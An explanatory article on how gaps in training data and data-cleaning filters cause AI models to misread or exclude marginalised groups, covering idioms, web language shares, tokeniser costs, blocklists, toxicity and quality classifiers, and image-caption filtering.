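# Missing Cultural Context in AI Training Data, and How It Misreads or Excludes Marginalised Groups

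## What cultural context is and why a model can lack it

AI models learn from training data, which includes the text, images, speech and human ratings that developers collect. Those data record some communities in detail and others hardly at all, or only as outsiders describe them. A model can therefore process every word of a message and still miss what it means to the person who wrote it. This risk is greater for marginalised groups, who have less power than others to decide how institutions describe and serve them. These groups include speakers of stigmatised dialects, Indigenous peoples, oppressed castes, disabled people and sexual minorities.

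Rachel Sibande, who works on AI for Africa at the Gates Foundation, described a hypothetical case at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. She was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. In her example, a health service in Malawi uses a model to advise pregnant women by message. A woman reports that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a health facility. Translated word for word into English, her message reads "I have thrown away water", and a system that looks for danger signs in the English text finds none. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) does not identify the language or any system.

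The language may be Chichewa, also called Nyanja, the most widely spoken language in Malawi. *Njanya English medical translation*, a phrase sheet from Medic to Medic, a charity that supports trainee health workers there, gives *potaya madzi* for passing urine. *Madzi* means water. The sheet has no entry for waters breaking, so any resemblance between the two expressions is a guess. If they are similar, a literal translation could mislead the reader by suggesting that the woman is only passing urine, which is harmless.

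*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp assistant of roughly this design for pregnant women and new mothers in India. It takes questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, but uses an English version to match symptoms against danger signs. The team tested it in each language on queries based on 150 patient profiles written by the project's partners. It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. It also marked five emergencies in English, six in Hindi and three in Assamese as same-day cases, so the total number of errors was similar across the languages. These counts are too small to show whether idiom, translation or chance caused the missed cases.

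### Why a rare expression gets a common meaning

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, it repeatedly predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) in text from the web, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model builds up a statistical record of which words occur together and in what contexts, without being given a separate set of definitions. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This second stage strongly shapes tone, helpfulness and caution, but it can correct how the model interprets a Malawian expression only if the expression comes up and someone involved understands it.

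Each word in "thrown away water" appears countless times in training data with its ordinary meaning, but the whole phrase, used for a medical event, may appear rarely or never. *Crossing the Threshold* (Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig, 2023) isolated this problem with an artificial language whose sentences consisted of the digits 0 to 9. Translating meant adding ten to each digit, so 3 became 13, except that 0 followed by 1 became 12 instead of 10 and 11. The researchers trained translation models of three sizes on up to ten million such sentences and varied how often the exception occurred. The smallest model got the exception wrong until about a tenth of the training data contained it, then abruptly began getting it right. Larger models changed in a similar way, but less abruptly. The models needed fewer examples when a special token always signalled the exception.

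Liu and colleagues point out that no real idiom appears in a tenth of all sentences. A language with a single exception probably also exaggerates the pull of the literal rule. The threshold therefore does not carry over to natural language, but the effect of frequency seems to. Liu and colleagues also tested Google Translate and DeepL on French, Finnish and Japanese idioms. Translations improved as the idiom became more common in a large collection of film and television subtitles, which they used because the companies' training data is undisclosed. At the end of 2022, DeepL still translated *avoir la dalle*, a French phrase for being starving, as having "the slab".

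Translation models also learn literal readings of idioms before figurative ones. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) tracked twenty English idioms through the training of English-to-Dutch models. Early in training, the models translated the "heart" in "by heart" with the Dutch word for the organ, and they learned the set translation later. Each of the twenty idioms occurred at least 200 times in the source collection. If an expression occurs only a handful of times, a model may well never learn to translate it other than literally.

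Newer models interpret far more idioms correctly, and the gap between languages has narrowed but not closed. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026), native speakers collected 2,278 familiar idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Low-resource languages, such as Tamil and Yoruba, have little digital text or speech for training, however many people speak them. Given four possible meanings and no context, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, picked the right one for 97.8% of idioms in the high-resource languages (Chinese, Japanese and Russian) and 84.0% in the low-resource ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8% and 92.5%, while Gemma-3, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored 96.4% and 67.3%. The choice of model matters because a health service with little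 money may well run the smaller one.

The same tests also showed the opposite mistake. When a sentence or dialogue used the words of an idiom literally, as when somebody really does kick a bucket, GPT-5.2 chose the literal meaning only 35.2% of the time in the high-resource languages. Well-known idioms mostly appear in their figurative sense, so a model may fall back on that sense. If so, both errors occur because the model favours the reading its data make most likely and gives too little weight to the situation. Context does help, and averaged over nine models, accuracy in the low-resource languages rose from 47% when the idiom stood in a single sentence to 54% in a conversation. But people who write to a health service on their phones seldom give that much context. Jha and colleagues describe their users' questions as short, underspecified and often in a mixture of languages.

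### What culture covers, and why a country is a poor stand-in

*Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, takes culture to mean the ideas, customs and social behaviour that make up a way of life. For a model that interprets messages and pictures, the relevant part is whatever a reader needs to know beyond vocabulary and grammar. This includes language variety, since the same word can be neutral in one dialect and rude in another. It also includes shared references. A photograph of a woomera, an Australian spear thrower, means little to a model that was never given the object's name. Norms of politeness matter too, because a blunt request may be normal in one place and insulting in another. So do taboos, such as those against putting sacred and profane words side by side, and history, since a date can also be the name of a massacre.

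Culture also determines who may say what. A word that members of a group use among themselves may be an insult from anyone else. At the same launch as Sibande, Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, described a related problem with a farming advice tool that speaks to women in a male-sounding voice, in a place where violence against women is common and trust is low. Even if the advice is correct, the women have reason not to use it.

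Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two points at which culture enters an AI system. The first is development, through data that record how particular people behave and through the categories and goals that developers take for granted. The second is use, when people who interpret things differently rely on the system's output. Problems arise when the cultures at these two points do not match. The paper covers only cultures within national and regional boundaries, a common and convenient choice because surveys, websites and test questions are usually sorted by country or language.

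Treating a country as a single culture hides differences within it. The critic Raymond Williams, whom *Global AI Cultures* cites, insisted on speaking of cultures in the plural, including those of social and economic groups inside one nation. A Dalit woman and a Brahmin man in the same Indian city may share a nationality and a first language but have quite different knowledge of what a surname reveals about caste. National averages also hide Deaf people, sexual minorities and speakers of African American English (the varieties of English that many Black Americans use). Language labels are not much better. Chair pointed out that people in Nairobi speak Sheng, which differs from the Kiswahili spoken in Mombasa, and a listener corrected her for calling Sheng Kiswahili at all. Almheiri and colleagues treat Arabic as four separate varieties, and class the one from the United Arab Emirates as better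 resourced than those of Egypt, Morocco and Syria.

Finer categories risk giving every group a fixed set of traits, which would produce more detailed stereotypes. Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that culture changes too much to encode permanently, and they do not aim for a perfectly competent system. This limits what adding data alone can achieve. The objection is weaker in cases like Sibande's, where the missing knowledge is a stable expression that any local midwife could explain.

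### Misreading, exclusion and the harms that follow

A misreading occurs when a system gives a message a meaning that the sender's own community would not. Exclusion means that a group's language, knowledge or people are absent from the data, or that the system serves them badly or not at all. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, Chair said, and Masakhane is building datasets for 50 of them. A speaker of one of the others may find that a service does not work in her language, but she knows this and can telephone the clinic instead. The woman whose waters have broken gets a fluent and friendly reply, and nothing alerts her or the service to the error. Having too little data about a language is one of the main reasons systems misread it. A developer who adds a language before the model can interpret it reliably therefore replaces exclusion with misreading, which can be worse when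 the question is medical and urgent.

Researchers classify the harm as allocative or representational, a distinction that goes back to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach in 2017 and, in research on language technology, to Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues in 2020. An allocative harm denies a person a resource or an opportunity, as when a model in a hiring process recommends less prestigious jobs to speakers of a marginalised dialect. A representational harm demeans a group or leaves it out. For example, an image generator that produces a mosque when asked to symbolise Islam reduces a history, a body of art and a political term to a building. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, add quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some users, as when a virtual assistant often fails to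 understand one dialect.

One event can involve more than one of these harms. In the Malawian case, the service works worse for women who use the local expression, and the harm becomes allocative when a woman who needed a referral does not get one. The distinction is useful mainly because each harm calls for different evidence. Comparing error rates between two groups of users will reveal a gap in service. An allocative harm is visible only in decisions and their consequences. A representational harm may leave no wrong answers to count, since each picture of a mosque is accurate by itself.

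Prabhakaran and colleagues classify harms into five types by what goes wrong between a system and a culture. The first is cultural barriers, which are gaps in performance and amount to quality-of-service harm. Second, developers can impose their own categories on people who classify the world differently. Third, safety measures can fail outside the setting that produced them. A pedestrian detector trained on Western streets may fail where drivers and walkers follow other rules about honking and crossing, and a moderation system may miss insults that only locals recognise. Fourth, a system may violate a community's values with output that seems acceptable elsewhere. The fifth is erasure, in which a system leaves out, trivialises or oversimplifies a people's knowledge, history or identity. Prabhakaran and colleagues rely on examples rather than measurements, so they do not establish how common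 any of these harms is. Their list does highlight offence against a norm where nobody loses a resource and the system works as its makers intended, which the other scheme handles awkwardly.

### From the web to the model

Cultural context can be lost in what people publish, what developers keep, how annotators label the data, and how the finished model behaves. Ziems and colleagues describe much the same sequence, and stress that researchers cannot work out why a group is missing from a model's output without records of where the data came from and what happened to it.

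The Malawian expression could be lost or misread at any of these points. Women may say it to a midwife but seldom write it down, so web crawls may never collect it. If a local health page does contain it, a filter (a rule or classifier that decides which documents stay in the training data) may discard the page because software failed to recognise the language. If the page survives, an annotator (a person who labels data or rates a model's answers) who knows only English may approve the literal translation, "I have thrown away water", as faithful. After any of these failures, the model may respond to a woman in labour with advice about drinking enough.

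## Which communities are on the web that models learn from

Most large collections of training text begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name maintains. Developers download its snapshots, each with a few billion pages, and filter them. The archive leans towards English even before this filtering. The nonprofit acknowledges this and is asking speakers of smaller languages to help widen the archive's coverage.

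*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested models in 30 languages and listed each language's share of pages in a 2026 snapshot beside its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below combines the two as pages per thousand speakers, assuming a snapshot of a billion pages. English, for example, would have 410.6 million pages for 1.5 billion speakers, or 274 pages per thousand.

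| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per 1,000 speakers in a billion-page snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 1,027 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 653 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 443 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 274 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 45 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 18 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 5.8 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 1.3 |

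English has about 47 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil, and more than 200 times as many as Tagalog. The number of speakers explains little of this, since Basque has as many pages as Tamil but less than a hundredth of the speakers. Wealth matters more. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

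These shares depend on software that guesses the language of each page. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so Tamil may have more pages than the table shows. Tagalog uses Latin letters, so undercounting is less likely to explain its small share. The software recognises only 160 languages, so a language missing from the statistics may have no pages or may not be one of the 160.

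A language's share of the web is also a good guide to how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of the result and the logarithm of the language's share. So a fall from 1% to 0.1% of pages matters about as much as a fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. The gap between languages with large and small shares has narrowed with successive models.

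Even when a language has a large share of the web, many of its speakers can be missing from it. In Bangladesh, 36.5% of people in rural areas use the internet, against 71.4% in cities, according to a government survey cited in *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026), a study of Bengali. The Bengali web is therefore likely to reflect city life more than village life. *Structural Silence* attributes the shortage of Bengali pages mainly to the economics of publishing and a lack of institutional investment, rather than to poor internet access, but this is an interpretation that the paper does not test.

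### Where the English pages come from

The language of a page does not identify the community behind it, because people also write in languages other than their first. The Philippine web, for example, is largely in English. This helps explain the low figure for Tagalog, but what Filipinos know may still reach a model through English pages.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to find out which countries are represented in C4, a widely used English corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They located the servers behind 175,000 random pages. Servers in the United States held 51.3% of the pages, or roughly 90,000. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States (about 3,000), the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (about 27), although each of these four countries has tens of millions of English speakers. C4's makers had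 already cleaned the corpus, partly with a blocklist, so the raw snapshot may have had a different balance.

The figure of 27 pages covers only sites hosted in Nigeria, so it leaves out any pages Nigerians wrote for sites hosted elsewhere. A newspaper in Lagos can rent space on a server in Virginia, and internet companies keep copies of popular sites in several countries, as Dodge and colleagues point out. Servers are also far more concentrated than writers. High-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025 and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026). Part of the gap in C4 therefore reflects where it is practical to host a website.

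Web addresses often don't show which country a page comes from. In an early 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, 55.38% of addresses had general endings such as .com, which aren't tied to a country, and 42.37% had national ones such as .ng for Nigeria. Nigerian English is very probably scarce in C4, but neither addresses nor server locations can show how scarce. A server's location in the United States also doesn't show whether the writer uses African American English or belongs to an Indigenous nation.

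### What page counts miss

Some knowledge, like the Malawian expression for waters breaking, may never appear on a web page. Neither may much of what people learn by listening and watching, such as how to address an elder or when a joke becomes an insult. Crawling more of the web will not recover knowledge that is not there. Recordings help, but a transcript leaves out tone and gesture, and often who was present. Nobody knows how much is missing, because page counts cover only what people have put online.

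A community that publishes little can also be the subject of many pages by outsiders, such as travel companies, missionaries, officials and foreign journalists. In pretraining, a model learns from a page in the same way whether or not the writer belongs to the community. It may therefore give a detailed, fluent account of the community that members would dispute.

Authorship is hard to measure at this scale, but state media are easy to identify. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced their pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones, because Chinese has so much other text. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in western China, whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Most of the Uyghur state media pages came from government-controlled outlets, so a model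 may learn the language partly from official accounts of the people who speak it. State media also supplied 7.0% of the Hausa pages, but nearly all of these came from editorially independent outlets, so they need not have the same effect. Differences in crawling and filtering may explain some of the variation between languages.

Other knowledge is missing because the people who hold it want to keep it private. A community may allow only initiated members to hear certain songs, or keep the location of a burial ground secret to protect it. Filling these gaps would itself be harmful, although to a developer they look the same as the gap left by a missing health leaflet. If such material is already online, an outsider may have published it without permission, and the text may not show that. The argument for leaving it out is that the community has the right to decide, whatever the effect on a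 model's accuracy.

### Machine-made pages in small languages

For some small languages, even the pages that exist are a poor record of how people speak. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, which has since closed. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took charge of the edition about four years before the article, he began by deleting almost everything. Nearly all the articles had come from people who did not speak Greenlandic. The language often uses one long word where English needs a sentence, which makes it hard for translation software. Contributors who cannot read the result cannot spot the errors.

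Other Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained uncorrected machine translation. Both figures are estimates, and they cover only Wikipedia.

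Faulty Wikipedia pages matter because Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of online text in a small language. A translation system trained on these pages will repeat their mistakes, and contributors may then use that system to write more pages. English has machine-translated text too. Dodge and colleagues found that the website that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent archive, where up to about a tenth of the patents had gone through translation software. But unlike Greenlandic, English has hundreds of millions of other pages to dilute the errors.

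### How rare forms can disappear

Machine-written text can make a language poorer even when it contains no mistakes. Suppose an expression occurs once in every 10,000 sentences, and a model has learned that rate perfectly. If the model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that none of them contains the expression is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If it writes only 1,000, as might happen in a small language, the chance is about 90%. If the expression is missing, a second model that learns only from those sentences cannot recover it. An expression that occurs once in every 100 sentences would almost certainly survive. Real models can make the loss worse by using common patterns too often.

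Researchers call the resulting decline in quality and variety *model collapse*. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it threatens communities with little data more than others, because their languages and views are already rare in the training data. Collecting new text from people is expensive, so these communities may also have to fill out their datasets with generated text, which worsens the problem. In one theoretical model they cite, cutting error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but a hundred times as much if a tenth is synthetic.

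Experiments support the general mechanism. In several that Jarvis and colleagues review, quality and variety fell when models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. But the worst failures often came when experimenters replaced the old data with generated text at every round, as in the calculation above. On the web, old pages mostly remain and people keep writing new ones, which should slow the loss. Jarvis and colleagues accept that the outcome may be milder than small experiments and theory suggest. They also note that human languages become more regular as each generation learns from the last, so some simplification is normal.

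The harm to particular small languages is thus an inference. It is reasonable where machine translations make up half of an important source, since less human writing is left to keep rare forms in use. But the Wikipedia estimates cover only the amount of machine-made text. To show that rare forms are disappearing, a study would have to track the same expressions through successive models.

### Why some languages cost more to process

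The imbalance also affects the price of using a model. Before a model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens, using a list built from sample text. A sequence of letters that is common in the sample gets its own token, while a rare word may be split into single letters or even parts of letters. Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once. A language that needs more tokens for the same content therefore costs more, takes longer to generate and leaves less room for documents or earlier messages.

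In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. With the tokeniser that OpenAI used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, Hindi took 1.57 times as many tokens as English for the same content, Odia 5.01 times, and Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki, 13.72 times. With the older GPT-4 tokeniser, Hindi took 4.78 times as many as English and Santali 12.76 times, so the gap with English narrowed greatly for Hindi but not for Santali. They estimate that, at November 2026 prices, a support service handling 100,000 chats a month with GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia. The estimate assumes that chats split into tokens in the same way as the test sentences.

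The scripts themselves are not the obstacle. A tokeniser from Sarvam AI, an Indian company, needed only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times as many for Santali. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokeniser as with another's.

African languages vary just as widely. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that the GPT-5 tokeniser used on average 1.35 times as many tokens per word for Hausa as for English, 1.85 times as many for Yoruba and 7.36 times as many for Amharic. With Google's Gemma 4, the ratio for Amharic fell to 2.47, but the ratio for Bambara in the N'Ko script was near nine on both. Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost, which overstates the burden for languages such as Zulu that express the same content in fewer, longer words.

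Splitting words into many tokens may also make models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites this result. But languages whose words split into many tokens usually also have few web pages, so the correlation cannot show how much of the lower accuracy comes from the tokeniser and how much from the lack of text.

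## How data cleaning removes text by and about minorities

Developers filter web pages before training because much of any crawl is menus, privacy notices, computer code, spam and pornography. Dodge and colleagues give counts for C4, an English corpus. The April 2019 snapshot held about 1.1 billion English pages. Rules against very short pages, placeholder text and similar material reduced these to 395 million, and a blocklist then removed another 30 million.

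These data-cleaning filters detect features that their makers associate with bad data, such as swear words or a low resemblance to Wikipedia. Although none of the filters targets a minority, they remove a larger share of a community's writing when those features are more common in it.

### Language identification

Language identification software labels the text of a page with a language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers keep the page if the score for the language they want passes a cutoff. The cutoff for English was 0.99 for C4 and 0.5 for Meta's first LLaMA models.

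*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) measured how such filters affect English pages from different parts of the world. The study gathered 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, extracted countries and occupations from these descriptions, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four of the filters were language identification tools. One of these, CLD2, removed pages from East Asian sites 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern European ones. Some pages mixed English with another language, while on others the names of local people, products and places lowered the score of English text. Asian sites still scored lowest on all four tools after adjusting for topic and length, although a country's wealth made no significant difference. Losing these pages makes it harder for English text to make up for the shortage of text in languages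 such as Tagalog.

The opposite error does more damage in small languages, because the software accepts text that is in another language or not in any language. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 collections, each supposedly in a single language. Fifteen collections contained no correct sentences, and in 87 less than half the text was usable. Much of the text labelled Shona in the mC4 dataset was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, taken from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, 48 of 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish, so a developer who trusted the labels would wrongly believe that the data covered languages such as Zambian Sign Language.

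Dataset-wide averages hide these errors. In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when every sentence counted equally, but only 72% were when every language counted equally. These figures are rough, because only one volunteer checked each sentence and some used dictionaries to judge languages they did not speak. Mistakes by the volunteers are unlikely to explain a collection with no correct sentences, however.

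Stricter filtering removes a lot of correct text along with the errors. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a more accurate language identifier to the worst collections in one dataset. The median share of correct text rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter discarded more than three-quarters of the correct text. In Lingala, a major language of central Africa, the correct share rose from 8% to 80%, but half the correct sentences were lost. A developer working on English would still have enough text after losing half the good pages, but what remains in Lingala may be too small to train anything useful.

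### Blocklists

C4's blocklist came from a search engine, which used it to keep certain words out of the suggestions that appear as people type. In training data, it removes any page that contains even one listed word. Dodge and colleagues classified the pages by dialect, compared the corpus before and after this step, and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes words that speakers use among themselves without offence.

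Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Length probably explains some of these other removals, since a long medical article has many chances to contain one listed word. The blocklist removed 7.6% of documents but 21% of the words and punctuation marks, so the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page kept.

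Cleaning was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnic group. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most removals in the sample were therefore what the list's makers intended, but the wrongly removed documents included ordinary writing about gay and lesbian life that could have balanced the pornography elsewhere on the web.

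The blocklist worsened a shortage of African American English that already existed. African American English made up 0.07% of the 365 million documents in the finished corpus, or about 255,000. If these were the 58% that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 beforehand, or 0.11% of 395 million. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted the documents directly and got similar figures: 447,032 before the blocklist and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%. Without the blocklist, the corpus would have kept about 166,000 more of these documents, but only about one document in 900 would have been in African American English.

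Both counts depend on software trained to recognise dialects using 60 million tweets matched with census data. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check over 1,000 of the texts the software had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the software rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore includes pages that share some of the dialect's vocabulary but aren't written in it.

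In a separate analysis of grammar, which supports the main finding, every feature of African American English that Deas and colleagues looked for became rarer after the blocklist was applied. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature beforehand and far less common afterwards. The blocklist may therefore have affected some speakers more than others, since use of these features varies with region and class.

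### Toxicity classifiers and guardrails

A toxicity classifier replaces the word list with a model trained on comments that people labelled as abusive or harmless. It estimates the probability that a sentence or document is toxic, and developers discard whatever scores above a cutoff. In principle it can use context, but it also learns the labellers' errors, such as mistaking an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness.

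Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, matched names on English web pages with a database of 10.8 million people and counted the mentions that each filter would remove. The classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus, removed 0.3% of mentions of Western men and 0.9% of mentions of Western women. C4's blocklist removed 2.3% and 4.2%, respectively. Pornographic performers accounted for part of the difference, so not every removal was a mistake. A popular alternative classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged as toxic, so the choice of classifier also affects whose mentions are removed.

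Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest audit so far, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, found the sentences that mention people by gender or region, and ran them through four training-data filters. Two were word lists, C4's blocklist and Hatebase, a list of slurs. The others were the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are separate classifiers that check prompts or answers for harm while a model is in use: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, built by academic researchers.

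| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
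| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The table gives the share of sentences mentioning each group that a system flagged. Four systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Three of these are guardrails from different developers, and the fourth is the C4 blocklist, an old word list used to filter training data. The other training-data filters showed little difference or a small one in the opposite direction, so the problem among filters was limited to that list.

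Stranisci and colleagues also calculated these percentages only from the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence is to be flagged. This selection can create a gap by itself. Suppose the blocklist flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 10 more about the first group but only 3 more about the second. The blocklist then accounts for 10 of 20 flagged sentences (50%) in the first group and 10 of 13 (77%) in the second, although it flags both groups at the same rate. Those percentages are almost exactly the blocklist's figures for cisgender and transgender people. A real difference is still plausible, since Dodge and colleagues found one for sexual orientation without selecting sentences this way, but the ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 may overstate or understate it.

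The figures for Central America need even more caution. Ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama cannot easily explain a rate of 99.3% on a list of mostly sexual words. A few pornographic or escort sites that repeat the same text with a country's name in it could produce that rate, but Stranisci and colleagues do not report how many sentences or websites it is based on. Until somebody checks, it is poor evidence of how filters treat Central Americans in general.

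Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They agreed with each other 85% of the time. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful ones, so the error rate across all flagged text is probably lower. Given the number of readers and their backgrounds, the results can't show what transgender people or Central Americans would want kept.

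Guardrails may also compound the effect of filters by blocking conversations about topics that filters have already thinned out in the training data. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately with the C4 blocklist, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, all four filters passed thousands of sentences that guardrails flagged for other reasons. Over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect.

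### Quality classifiers

Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters. A common type is a classifier trained to distinguish a reference collection, assumed to be good, from random web pages. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages recommended by Reddit users as its reference collection. The classifier gives each word or short sequence of words a weight, adds up the weights on a page and converts the total into a probability that the page belongs with the reference texts. Pages with higher probabilities are more likely to enter the training data.

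Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

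The filter's scores had little to do with quality in the usual sense. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction. In effect, the filter measures how closely a text resembles encyclopaedias, books and popular news. A grandmother's first-person account of a local remedy is therefore at a disadvantage, however accurate it is.

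Lucy and colleagues found the same preference for certain subjects in several quality filters. Filters trained on recommended links gave high scores to news sites, and pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Contrary to expectation, nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even on the same topic, partly because companies publish short, repetitive product lists.

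Another type of quality filter scores a page by how predictable it is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Ziems and colleagues warn that such a model can be fitted too closely to a small corpus and then reject minority dialects and low-resource languages. The result could be worse if a developer trained the model on the machine-translated Greenlandic or Inuktitut Wikipedia, because the filter could then score translated errors higher than the way people actually write. This is an inference from how the filter works, and no audit has tested it in those languages.

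### Matching images with captions

Models that handle images learn from images paired with text, usually the description that a web page supplies for screen readers. Many descriptions are missing or useless, so developers often filter the pairs with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with English text. CLIP converts each image and its text into lists of numbers, and developers keep the pair if the cosine similarity of the two lists, a measure of how closely they match, is above a cutoff. The DataComp project chose a cutoff of 0.243, which kept the best-matching 30% of pairs.

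Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million image-text pairs. Pairs with English text passed 48% of the time, more often than those in any other common language. Pairs whose text mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than pairs mentioning other identities. Pairs from many non-Western websites also passed less often. In a sample of 11,000 images with one visible face, face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after.

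The software infers gender from appearance, sometimes incorrectly. The results are also mixed, since images that the researchers' method grouped with Black faces passed more often than those it grouped with white faces. Image descriptions are better on some websites than on others, which could lower a group's pass rate without any bias in CLIP. Hong and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

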